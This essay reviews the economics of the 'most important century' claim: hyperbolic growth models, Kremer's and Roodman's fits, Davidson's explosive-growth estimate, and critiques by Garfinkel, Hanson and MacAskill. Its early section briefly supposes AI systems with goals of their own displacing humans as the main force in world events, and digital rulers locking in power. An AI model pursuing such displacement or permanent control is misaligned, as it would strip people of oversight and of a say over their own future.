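# How the case for a decisive century moved from world growth history to automated AI research

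## The claim that this century is decisive, and the growth arithmetic it relies on

Some writers on the long-term future make the pivotal-century claim, which is that events of this century will probably fix humanity's long-run future more than those of any other century. They have argued for it in two main ways. The growth-history argument starts from the record of world output and population, whose growth seems to have sped up over thousands of years and to point to an explosion fairly soon. The automated-research argument starts from AI systems that do AI research and so speed up AI progress. Defenders of the claim relied mostly on growth history around 2020 and 2021, and have relied mostly on automated research since 2023. Both arguments use the same few lines of mathematics about quantities that grow faster the larger they get.

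### The claim as Karnofsky put it in 2021

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Open Philanthropy, outlined the argument on 30 June 2021 in *"Most important century" series*. *The Most Important Century*, on his blog Cold Takes, collects the posts that followed. He thinks there is a good chance that this century's technology will displace humans of the present kind as "the main force in world events", which would give people now alive the last chance to shape the handover. The successors might be "digital people" (conscious minds that run as software) or AI systems with goals of their own. He also thinks there is a good chance that they will found very stable civilisations that fill the galaxy for billions of years, so the handover could determine what those civilisations are like. He takes no view on whether any of this would be good.

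Karnofsky's argument centres on PASTA, a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, his name for AI that can do research across science and engineering. In 2021 he put the chance of AI with effects on that scale at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. If something like PASTA arrives this century, he gives at least even odds that this is the most important century for humans, and at least 25% that it is the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy. If the AI in his forecast is treated as the same thing as PASTA, multiplying these odds by the two-thirds chance gives roughly one in three for humans and one in six for the galaxy. He offers these as rough lower limits, but they are well below "probably". He says the title of the series was largely a wake-up call.

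The claim has two parts, speed and permanence, which need separate support. Karnofsky himself considers permanence the weaker part, and he rightly calls his main treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". *Weak point in "most important century"* defines lock-in as a state where key features of a society, such as who holds power or which ideology dominates, stay in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. Emperors have always wanted this and failed, because they died, new generations held other values, they could not watch everyone, and droughts and shortages upset their plans. Digital people need not age, a digital ruler could copy himself to watch everyone, and a virtual society could reset itself whenever some protected feature changed. Competition between societies is harder to remove, as a critique on the blog Overcoming Bias had stressed. Karnofsky answers that one power might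 win outright, rivals might divide up the galaxy by treaty, or settlements might prove easier to defend than to attack.

The human version of the claim holds even without lock-in, since people would still have one chance to shape the transition to a world they no longer run. Karnofsky also tries to save part of the galactic version. He supposes that the century could end in lock-in, in ruthless competition with predictable results, or in an open future where things keep changing. He argues that the choice among these would itself be the most important event of all, even if the result were an open future. This is hard to reconcile with another of his points, that an open society keeps getting new chances to lock itself in, while a few years under a government bent on lock-in could fix the outcome permanently. If so, an open future this century might only postpone the decisive moment.

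Rapid growth gives some support to the claim that the outcome would be permanent. Karnofsky suggests that whoever developed PASTA a few months before everyone else might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead in technology, and with it the power to end competition. But growth arithmetic alone shows only how fast output rises, not whether the resulting society would last.

The argument also depends on speed to place the change in this century. Karnofsky admits that the claim sounds "wild", but replies that every alternative is wild too. Even if humanity spreads through the galaxy 100,000 years from now, people alive today still belong to the tiny sliver of time in which a nearly lifeless galaxy fills up. On a chart of galactic history, the delay would be less than a pixel wide. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks our era is ordinary, but it does little to show that the change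 will come this century, and Karnofsky grants that the slower view lacks the same urgency for the present generation.

A related argument also fails to show why this century in particular would be decisive. *This could be the most important century*, a summary by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts world growth at under 0.1% a year for the first 99% of human history and over 2% since the Industrial Revolution. An economy doubles in about 700 years at 0.1% and in about 35 at 2%. The faster rate cannot last long by historical standards. According to Cold Takes, another 8,200 years of it would require more than one economy the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. Growth must therefore stall, collapse or explode at some point in the next ten thousand years, but placing that change in this century requires a reason to expect acceleration soon.

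### Steady and accelerating growth

Let A stand for the level of technology, meaning how much a society, or an AI developer, gets out of given inputs. A simple model of its growth is

dA/dt = kA^p

where dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, k is a constant and the exponent p fixes how strongly the present level of A helps to raise it further. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p−1). Everything depends on whether that rate falls, holds or climbs as A gets larger.

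- When p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. A may still become enormous, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With p = 0 the path is a straight line, and with p = ½ it is a quadratic.
- When p equals 1, the growth rate is constant and so is the doubling time. This is exponential growth, the pattern of compound interest.
- When p is above 1, the growth rate climbs with A and doublings get shorter. This is hyperbolic growth, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

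A worked example shows how A can become infinite by a finite date. Each time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(p−1), so each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before it. If p is about 1.5, 2^(1−p) is about 0.7. If the first doubling takes 10 years, the next takes 7, then 4.9, then 3.4, and so on without end. These durations form a geometric series that sums to 10/(1 − 0.7), or 33.3 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into a third of a century. Most of the growth comes near the end. The first ten doublings take 32 years and five months and increase A about a thousandfold, and A passes a million times its starting value only about ten days before the end.

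By the same equation, if A is now growing at a rate g, it becomes infinite in 1/((p−1)g) years. At 2% a year, that happens in 100 years if p = 1.5, in 500 years if p = 1.1, and never if p = 1. A modest error in p can therefore move the explosion out of this century, which is one reason arguments about the historical data have persisted.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a toy model from 1985 in which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff applied this idea to machines. Solomonoff imagined that AI systems took over the work of improving computer chips, so that every doubling of chip speed also doubled the speed of the researchers. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third takes half a year, so chip speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. In this model, p is 2.

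Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, doubts that anyone in the field believes the infinity will happen. People who use these models expect them to stop matching reality before then, much as exponential growth in an animal population turns out to be the early part of an S-curve once food runs short. Something the equation leaves out must take over before the infinite date. The model is still useful if it fits over a wide enough range of A, and a hyperbola that holds for only a few years may cover many orders of magnitude. But the equation does not show where the growth stops, and it matters a good deal for the pivotal-century claim whether the ceiling is ten times the present level or a billion times.

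Ord also questions the form of the equation. Setting dA/dt to a power of A is convenient, but it means that any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. If dA/dt = A log A instead, A outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date. A also stays finite in any loop that takes a fixed amount of time to complete, however much it gains on each pass, because only finitely many passes fit before a given date. A record of accelerating growth is therefore weaker evidence for a hyperbola than the three regimes suggest. Whether growth is hyperbolic matters less for whether a century could see drastic change, since growth that merely outruns every exponential can be drastic enough.

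### Where the growth comes from

So far p is just a number. To see what might push it above 1, economists model research itself. The equation that both sides of the later debate use comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995:

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

E is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The equation omits a constant for their productivity because a choice of units absorbs it. The exponent λ, at most 1, captures duplicated work and the difficulty of coordinating large groups. Two teams may chase the same discovery, for example, so twice the researchers produce less than twice the progress. With λ = 0.5, doubling E raises the pace by only 41%. The exponent β, above 0, captures ideas getting harder to find. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of E^λ/A^β, so for a given E, growth slows as A rises, and a larger β slows it more.

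If research effort never changes, the equation reduces to the earlier one with p = 1 − β, which is below 1, and growth slows down for good. Steady growth needs effort that keeps rising. If E grows at a constant rate n, the growth rate of A settles at λn/β. This is roughly how Jones explained the modern record. Technology has advanced exponentially because the population behind it grew exponentially too.

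The best-known evidence on how heavy the drag is in practice comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper splits growth in a range of industries, products and firms into the effective number of researchers and the productivity of each. It finds that the number of researchers has risen substantially while their productivity has fallen sharply. Its standard example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips, which now takes more than 18 times as many researchers to sustain as it did in the early 1970s.

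The finding does not by itself refute runaway growth, although it is often taken to. If we roughly assume that density doubled twenty times over the period, an 18-fold rise in effort means that each doubling took about 15% more researchers than the last. Had each doubling of chip density also brought in 20% more research effort, the doublings would have sped up despite the falling productivity. In Solomonoff's story, each doubling brings in 100% more. Real chip-making also needs growing amounts of capital, as Ord notes, and has physical limits, so this calculation is not a forecast. But it does show that a strong enough feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns.

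A toy example in the Cold Takes volume shows what such a loop does when there is no hurdle. A hundred people make a hundred units of goods a year, every ten units are enough to make one more copy of a person, and the hundred people have five ideas, which raise productivity by 5%. Karnofsky ran this forward in a spreadsheet until the numbers became too large for the program. When he made the population grow at a fixed exponential rate instead, the spreadsheet ran for about a thousand simulated years without trouble. The first version grew so much faster because more output led to more people, who had more ideas. The example is generous because the same flow of ideas always raises productivity by the same percentage, however advanced the economy becomes, which means that β is zero in the research equation.

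With the drag put back in and research effort rising in proportion to A, the exponent becomes p = 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 only if λ is larger than β (later work on AI uses r for the ratio λ/β). Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series* describes how the proportionality might have held for most of history, when more food meant more people and more people meant more ideas. It broke about two hundred years ago, when richer societies stopped turning extra output into extra children. In Karnofsky's view, AI could restore it if output could buy more artificial researchers. The growth-history argument concerns the past of the whole economy and the automated-research argument concerns the AI industry, but both depend on whether some loop feeds output back into research strongly enough to overcome diminishing returns.

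## The growth-history argument, 2020–2021

Writers making the growth-history argument in 2020 and 2021 explained ten thousand years of accelerating growth with a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, more ideas raise output, and more output supports more people. Cold Takes illustrates one turn of this loop with eight people living on eight units of food. Each person has one idea, and each idea raises the food supply by half. The eight increases compound to multiply the food supply by about 26, to 205 units, which feed 205 people, who have 205 ideas.

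The step from people to ideas depends on what economists call non-rivalry. Only one farmer can use a plough at a time, but any number can use its design, which takes no more work to invent if a million people copy it. The step from output to people comes from Thomas Malthus. When food is scarce, a surplus lets more children survive, until population growth brings income per person back to where it was.

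### Kremer's model and the population record

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined the two steps in a short model, where N is population and A is technology. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output than the last. If land accounts for about a third of output, which Kremer considers a generous figure, income per person is A/N^(1/3). When technology improves, population rises until income returns to the level at which births match deaths. Since that level never changes, N stays in proportion to A³, and doubling technology eventually raises population eightfold.

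Kremer assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so the growth rate of technology (A) is proportional to population (N). The growth rate of N is then also proportional to N. This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 2, the same as in Solomonoff's story about computer chips.

In this simple version, ideas never get harder to find. Kremer also tried Jones's research equation, in which they do. If the whole population N counts as research effort, the population growth rate is proportional to N to the power λ − β/3. Here β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is divided by three because each gain in technology brings a much larger proportional gain in the number of possible inventors. Growth in the old loop could therefore accelerate as long as β was less than three times λ. When research effort grows only in proportion to A, β must be less than λ,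 which is a much stricter condition.

Kremer checked the prediction against estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990, most of them from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The estimates rise from 125,000 people to 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 5.3 billion in 1990. Growth averaged less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, 0.037% from 10,000 BC to AD 1, 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600, and about 2% in the 1960s. Across 37 periods, growth was about half a percentage point faster for each extra billion people. Population size alone accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when Kremer gives long periods more weight than short ones, which he thinks is the better method.

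His other test compares regions that were cut off from one another, so it does not need a long series of ancient population totals. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If the number of people drives invention, the largest landmass should have pulled ahead, because it started with the most people. By 1500, levels of technology followed the order of land area. The Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and fire-making, which mainland Australians had, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology had nothing to do with population, the four inhabited regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, and all five regions one time in 120.

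This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only five cases, and large landmasses also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The quantities fit less well than the ranking. When Kremer set the model to reproduce the Old World's population density in 1500, it gave the Americas only about a sixth of the density in his own data.

Kremer did not expect the acceleration to last. In the fuller version of his model, the birth rate cannot rise without limit, so technology eventually grows faster than population and income per person starts to rise. Above a certain income, people have fewer children, and population growth slows.

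### Roodman's fitted explosion date

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, studied the same pattern for Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. He used world output instead of population because he thinks output is a better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate. His series starts in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion a year in 1990 dollars, which is 4 million people times a subsistence income of $400, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so the output series before then is mostly population multiplied by a roughly constant income. Roodman's fit and Kremer's therefore share much of their ancient evidence and are not two independent confirmations.

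Fits of this kind have gone wrong before. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population data and projected, evidently as a joke, an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. World population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

Roodman wanted a method that allows for luck, so he borrowed mathematics that economists use to price financial options. In his model, output follows a trend, but random shocks disturb it at every moment, and each shock affects all later output. A plague that delayed the wheel by a thousand years would also delay whatever depends on the wheel. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) estimates that, apart from the shocks and a constant term, the growth rate rises with output to the power 0.55, with a standard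 error of 0.05. That makes the exponent p about 1.55, so each doubling of output takes about 68% as long as the one before.

Histories simulated with the fitted model vary widely. Of the twenty that Roodman plots from 10,000 BC, one explodes by 3000 BC and others have not exploded by AD 5000, while the median date for an explosion is 1527. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. Starting from the known output of 2019, the model gives a median explosion date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side, and a 1 in 10^69 chance that no explosion ever comes. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, but it made almost no difference.

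The tiny probability holds only if the equation is right, and Roodman's own checks give reasons to doubt it. He refitted the model to the data up to a given year, simulated the path to the next observation and compared it with what happened. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the simulations, which suggests that the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern. The four observations since 1990 were at low percentiles.

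His colleague Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that models like this one imply that the world economy should already be growing at about 7% a year, when the actual rate over the previous twenty years was about 3.5%. That gap largely explains why Roodman's model puts the first year of growth above 30% as early as 2043. Leaving shocks aside, a hyperbola with p at 1.55 reaches infinity in 26 years if growth is now 7%, and in 52 years if it is 3.5%. Davidson's alternative model keeps the acceleration but starts from recent growth, which delays explosive growth by about 40 years and would move Roodman's date to the 2080s. That is still this century, but another error of the same size would push it into the next.

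Roodman did not believe output would become infinite, but he thought it a mistake to dismiss the model for implying that it would. The equations ignore the time inventions take to spread, a delay that would keep output finite, though perhaps enormous. They also leave out natural resources. When he added a stock of resources that economic activity runs down, the simulated economy exploded and then collapsed. He concluded that the human system is unstable over the long run. If the old pattern continues, he expects some sort of economic explosion, most plausibly through AI, but he also takes collapse seriously. This claim is much weaker than a prediction of an explosion in 2047, and is about as much as the evidence can support.

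Roodman's argument from economic theory depends less on the ancient data. The standard models descended from Robert Solow's work produce steady growth because they assume that technology and population grow at fixed rates. Roodman instead lets output increase every input. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and makes one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so every input rises from 2 to 6 and output rises ninefold to 36.

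Growth can still take off even if ideas get harder to find. In Roodman's illustrative model, an economy at a standstill is unstable, and can either take off or decay, as long as β, which measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances, is below 10. He estimates β at about 4 from Bloom and colleagues' US data. But the result assumes that output can buy more of every input, including people.

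### The missing link and how AI could replace it

The loop weakened when rich countries stopped turning extra output into extra children. Davidson dates this change, called the demographic transition, to about 1880. Poorer countries went through the change later, and world population growth kept rising until the 1960s.

Davidson calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Before 1880, labour, capital and technology were all accumulable, and doubling all three more than doubles output. When labour is no longer accumulable, the feedback from output to capital and technology is too weak to make growth accelerate. Output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady 2% or so a year since 1900. Davidson prefers Jones's explanation for this steady growth, which is that the number of researchers has grown steadily.

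This account explains why Roodman's curve overshoots recent growth. It also removes much of the support for the 2047 date, which assumes that the feedback loop continues even though one of its links has broken. Davidson accepts this, and would trust such models about the future only if AI systems can replace human workers.

He imagines AI robots that do any job a person can do, at lower cost. Firms could then use their output to build more robots, so labour would again be able to grow with output, restoring the feedback loop.

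Davidson reaches the same conclusion by treating AI as capital. If a company keeps buying laptops, the extra ones eventually add nothing, because nobody is left to use them. But if AI replaces both the laptop and its user, extra capital keeps increasing output. With this one change, growth models, many of which economists built to explain growth since 1900, typically predict explosive growth. This argument doesn't depend on ancient data, but Davidson thinks explosive growth would require AI that rapidly automates a wide range of tasks in production, in research and in putting new technology to use.

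### Davidson's probability and the objections

Davidson defines explosive growth as world output growing more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. At 30%, the economy doubles in under three years. He wanted to test a forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who had estimated about a 50% chance by 2050, and 80% by 2100, of AI that raises growth to 20–30% a year. If economists had strong grounds to expect growth of about 3% until 2100, her forecast would have to be wrong.

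He found no such grounds, and put the chance of explosive growth this century above 10%. He reached this by multiplying a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a more than one-third chance that explosive growth then follows. In his guide to the report's appendices, he gives his current estimate as about 30%. This is consistent with the 10% figure, which is a lower limit, but the gap between them shows how loosely the argument constrains the probability.

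The economists in the survey he cites were much more sceptical. All of them thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. Davidson replies that they were shown growth figures only from 1900 onwards and that the survey did not mention advanced AI. That is a fair complaint, but it does not show that they would have answered differently with that information.

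An obvious objection is that 30% is far above any annual growth rate on record. Even China, while catching up with richer countries, never sustained more than 10%. Davidson answers that the rates of 0.3% in 1400 and 3% in 1900 were also unprecedented. This is a good reply to the claim that explosive growth is impossible, but it gives no reason to think such growth is likely.

Davidson replies that the models already include diminishing returns to research and still predict explosive growth if AI can replace workers. A sharper version of the objection is that ideas became so hard to find in the twentieth century that growth would have stopped accelerating regardless of birth rates. Davidson thinks this is unlikely because, in several models, growth would have kept accelerating if population had kept responding to output, and the fall in birth rates would have ended the acceleration even with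 much milder diminishing returns. This reply will not persuade everyone, since it relies on the kind of models the objector doubts.

Davidson concedes more to the objection about bottlenecks. Philippe Aghion and colleagues showed in 2017 that a single essential task that nobody can automate may hold back the whole economy. People might insist on human carers, for example. Regulation, the time it takes to mine and move materials, or slow physical experiments could also limit growth. Davidson thinks it less than 50% likely that any such bottleneck would prevent 30% growth. This judgement is the weakest part of his estimate that advanced AI has a one-in-three chance of leading to explosive growth, because much of the estimate depends on it and he admits that he spent very little time on the question.

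Economic statistics also showed little sign of approaching explosive growth. The economist William Nordhaus ran seven tests on American data up to 2014. Five suggested that the economy was not heading for explosive growth, and two suggested that it was but would not reach it until around 2100. Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth before 2040 and left his probabilities for later decades almost unchanged.

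Without advanced AI, he expects growth to slow over the century, because slower population growth means fewer new researchers. The same theory implies stagnation if AI cannot replace workers and possibly explosive growth if it can, so using it to forecast growth requires forecasting AI first.

### How Karnofsky used the growth record

Roodman and Davidson both worked for Karnofsky's foundation, and Davidson thanks Karnofsky for prompting the investigation. The 2021 series and the two reports should therefore count as the work of one group. Karnofsky combined Roodman's result with his own argument that today's growth cannot last another 10,000 years. Growth of 2% a year for 8,200 years would multiply output by more than 10^70, which he compares with the number of atoms in the galaxy. Value need not be proportional to atoms, but it is hard to imagine any measure of output rising that far.

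This removes the presumption that steady growth is the safe forecast, but it does not show when growth would change. For the timing, Karnofsky cited Roodman's projection that the economy would reach infinite size this century if the historical pattern continued.

AI was already the expected cause of explosive growth. According to Cold Takes, standard growth models imply that any technology able to automate innovation fully would cause an "economic singularity". PASTA, the AI that automates research in Karnofsky's series, would be such a technology. Most of the models he relies on assume that machines take over both research and the production of goods, but in a footnote to Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he says he thinks automating research alone would be enough.

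That is already close to the automated-research argument, but the feedback loop he describes involves the whole economy. More resources buy more AI systems, which generate ideas in every field that lead to more resources. The later version only requires AI systems to improve AI research.

To estimate when PASTA would arrive, Karnofsky relied mainly on forecasts about AI rather than on economic history. One forecasting method compared AI models with brains by the number of computations they perform. In 2021 no AI model was 1% as large as a human brain on this measure. Karnofsky expected that by the end of the century developers would be able to afford to train brain-sized models on extremely difficult tasks. The method's predictions agreed with a survey of AI researchers, and both implied that something like PASTA was more likely than not this century.

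Growth history supported this case in three ways. In his note on the subject, Karnofsky considers what his argument would lose if the record showed no steady acceleration.

- It provided a forecast of timing from outside the study of AI. Roodman's curve ended around 2047, and Cotra gave even odds of transformative AI by 2050. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the curve extends a loop that had already weakened and contains no information about computers.
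- It answered the objection that a forecast of explosive growth breaks with a long record of normal growth and so needs extraordinary evidence. Over ten thousand years, the steady growth since 1900 is the exception. For this purpose it is enough that growth has sped up greatly before, whether smoothly or in jumps.
- It supported the theory. Growth models imply that automated research would cause an explosion, and they are easier to believe if the same feedback explains the past. If the past did not fit, the theoretical argument would remain, but its central mechanism would have lost its main historical example.

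Karnofsky thought his conclusions would hold under a different reading of the record, such as the economist Robin Hanson's sequence of separate growth modes, though the arguments would be "some amount weaker". That is plausible for the reply about normal growth, which requires only a few large jumps. The timing forecast is more fragile because it depends on the shape of the whole curve, and critics were already disputing whether the ancient data could establish that shape.

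## Objections to the historical record and the fallback position, 2019–2022

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford University, tested the strict form of Kremer's claim in a hobby project published as *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). The claim is that from the start of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate of the world economy tended to rise in proportion to its size. This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent p of 2. Garfinkel found very little evidence for the claim. He accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but sees almost no evidence that this continued an older trend.

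### What the ancient figures can support

As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Later figures are better but still rough. Garfinkel recalls that as late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

Garfinkel also asked what shape the figures have if taken at face value. A regression over the whole of history can't settle this, because a single jump in the population growth rate, such as from zero to a steady 2% in 1700, would also give a p above 1, the value for steady exponential growth. He instead started in 10,000 BC and added the later observations one by one. Until about 1750, p was not significantly above 1. When he gave long periods more weight, p was above 1 for most of the range, but mainly because of one observation, for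 10,000 to 5000 BC, when farming began. Without it, the estimates showed no acceleration until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

The data up to 1700 put p between about 0.8 and 1.5. That range excludes Kremer's value of 2, but it includes both steady growth and an acceleration almost as strong as the one Roodman fitted (p = 1.55). The early figures therefore don't support a hyperbola, but they don't rule out one milder than Kremer's. Garfinkel thinks they are too unreliable to show much in either direction.

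Archaeologists also estimate past populations by counting the charcoal, bones and other remains that they can date to each period. Most of the regional graphs Garfinkel looked at show a burst of growth, which researchers often link to the start of intensive farming, followed by a flat or falling population. During the millennia with a burst, growth was about as fast as in the usual estimates for AD 1 to 1500. If these figures are right, growth may not have sped up between early farming and the late Middle Ages. But Garfinkel only read these results off published graphs, and he put the chance that they are useless for this purpose at about one in three.

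He leans towards seeing the Industrial Revolution instead as a one-off change from a slow-growing kind of economy to a fast-growing one. As far as he knows, most prominent economic historians see it this way. Before industry, nearly all energy came from plants that people ate, fed to animals or burned, which made it very hard to raise energy use per person beyond a certain level. Fossil fuels removed that limit. The revolution also began in Britain, although China was about as advanced and had something like 30 times as many people. This is hard to explain if more people produce more ideas and so faster growth.

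### The replies under Garfinkel's post

The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the estimates for AD 1 to 1500 were very noisy, and that losing them removed one piece of evidence for smooth acceleration. His own arithmetic depends heavily on them. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate would have produced about 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. Kremer's figures give only about 42-fold for that earlier period, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low, and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold, which is close enough to 42 that errors in the estimates could explain the difference.

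Christiano still preferred smooth acceleration with random shocks. A model with three separate growth rates has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He also thought it inconsistent to reject ancient population figures as guesswork while relying on historians' general sense that there were two great revolutions. As for China, a delay of a few centuries is small compared with the random variation in Roodman's model, which is about 500 years at that stage of history.

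Garfinkel called the point about historians fair, but he found it hard to believe that one process drove growth in all three kinds of society. Foragers who keep moving can't build up much capital, while farmers can clear land and breed draught animals. Christiano accepted a jump for the shift to farming. If total food is what people forage plus what they farm, and only the farmed part is increasing, overall growth speeds up when farming becomes a large share. He saw no comparable explanation for a jump at the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel had listed seven differences between farming and industrial economies, but Christiano saw no obvious reason for all of them to change at once.

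Roodman objected to testing p = 2. Any p above 1 is enough for an explosion, so rejecting p = 2 is weak evidence about whether history points to one. Garfinkel accepted this. Roodman in turn accepted that growth may have sped up in separate episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all of them are in the past. He also noted that nobody had a simple theory that would produce such episodes from equations for how an economy's present state changes its growth.

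The two sides ended up closer than the post's title suggests. Garfinkel thought that even if growth has risen in jumps, the two jumps so far in human history make at least one more jump more likely than not. His argument undermined only the case for expecting the next acceleration this century.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had already tried to derive a date from the rival reading. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) fitted world output since two million BC with a few periods of steady growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. The model allows abrupt or gradual transitions between modes. The move to farming was sharp, because farmers and hunters competed for land and labour, while the move to industry has been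 so slow that, in the model, industry becomes the larger part of the economy only in 2020.

Hanson's model of successive growth modes has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best simple hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. To extend the pattern backwards, Hanson added the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled about every 34 million years. With this mode included, each mode was about 140 to 250 times as fast as the one before. If the next one is faster by a similar factor, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In Hanson's example, the transition becomes noticeable in 2041, and within six years output grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

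He called these results "fantastic", but argued that a forecast of farming or industry would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand. Even in a much slower growth mode, with the economy doubling every two years, it would double twenty times in forty years. He thought growth would very likely reach physical limits within a few decades.

The forecast is based on three ratios, one of which compares the growth of brains with the growth of an economy. If Hanson is right to treat the ratios as random draws from a single distribution, the next one is as likely as any of the other three to be the largest or the smallest of the four. This gives it an even chance of falling outside the range seen so far, and the data don't show how far outside. The narrow range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is therefore mostly an accident of having so few cases.

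The forecast also changes with the form of the model. Hanson's other version, a plain sum of four exponentials, fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8%, but its next doubling time ranges from under three weeks to four years. The predicted dates also vary widely. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120. When Hanson refitted his preferred model to data up to 1900, the doubling time for industry hardly changed, but the date when industry became dominant moved from 2020 to about 2060. He concluded that the model is worse at predicting timing than growth rates, which makes it less useful for identifying a particular century as decisive.

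Recent growth is also a problem for the preferred model, which implies growth of roughly 5.5% a year in 2020, when the old and new modes should contribute equally. Davidson's figure for the previous two decades was about 3.5%. Hanson acknowledged in *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that the figures for the forager and early farming eras are "pretty poor".

### MacAskill's low prior

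Defenders of the pivotal-century claim needed evidence from growth that this century is special, because they faced an objection that doesn't depend on historical data. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, made it in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019) and developed it in a book chapter, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). If civilisation lasts for n centuries, only one of them can be the most influential, so the chance that it is ours, before looking at any evidence, is 1/n. MacAskill's 2019 post used a rough figure of a million centuries. Even if the most influential one must fall in the first tenth of that time, the chance is only 1 in 100,000.

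Strong evidence can overcome a low prior. Anyone who deals a shuffled pack of cards sees a sequence with a prior probability of about 1 in 10^68, and rightly believes it. But if the cards came out in perfect order, the natural conclusion would be that nobody had shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the belief that one lives at the most important time in history is like the ordered pack, because faulty reasoning is an obvious alternative explanation. People pay more attention to what is happening around them than to what might happen in a thousand years, and those who want more work on preventing extinction have a motive to believe the danger is high now.

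MacAskill also estimated roughly how strong the evidence is. Raising the probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 takes evidence that is about 10,000 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If just one of the last hundred centuries would have looked decisive to the people living in it, the evidence is at most 100 times as likely, and the probability rises only to about 1 in 1,000. He thinks one in a hundred is a cautious figure, given how momentous the rise of Christianity, the Reformation or the world wars must have seemed at the time.

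This part of the argument depends on how one describes the evidence. Many generations have felt that their time was special, but few could point to a measurable fact like today's growth rate, which cannot last another ten thousand years. MacAskill calls fast economic and technological progress the strongest argument that the present is unusually influential, because faster progress makes people more likely to find whichever invention settles the future. If there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth, he says, there is at least a 10% chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. But dividing that 10% equally among the period's hundred centuries gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance, which is far too low to say that ours is probably the most influential.

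To raise the figure further, defenders needed evidence that favored this century over the next ninety-nine. A growth curve that explodes around 2047 would have provided it. The 2019 post lists the long-run acceleration of growth as evidence for the claim, because it suggests that the fastest growth ever will come fairly soon. Garfinkel's criticism weakened the evidence for this acceleration more than any other part of the growth record.

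### Replies to the low prior

In the comments on the 2019 post, Toby Ord suggested starting instead from a Jeffreys prior, a standard rule for estimating an unknown chance with little information. It makes people who live early in history more likely to be the influential ones. If the decisive moment is assumed to be possible in any century, then after n centuries without it, the rule gives a chance of 1/(2n + 2) for the next one. This is about 1 in 4,000 if one counts 2,000 centuries of human existence, and about 1 in 200 if one counts only the hundred centuries since farming began. MacAskill objected that the answer depends heavily on whom one counts, and that the rule would have placed the most influential people in the distant past.

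Greg Lewis, another commenter, pointed out that someone deciding whether to spend money now or save it only needs to compare the present with times the money could reach, perhaps the next thousand years. MacAskill agreed that it is much easier to believe that people today can do the most good within that period, though he still thought it unlikely. This claim is also weaker than the pivotal-century claim, which compares this century with every other.

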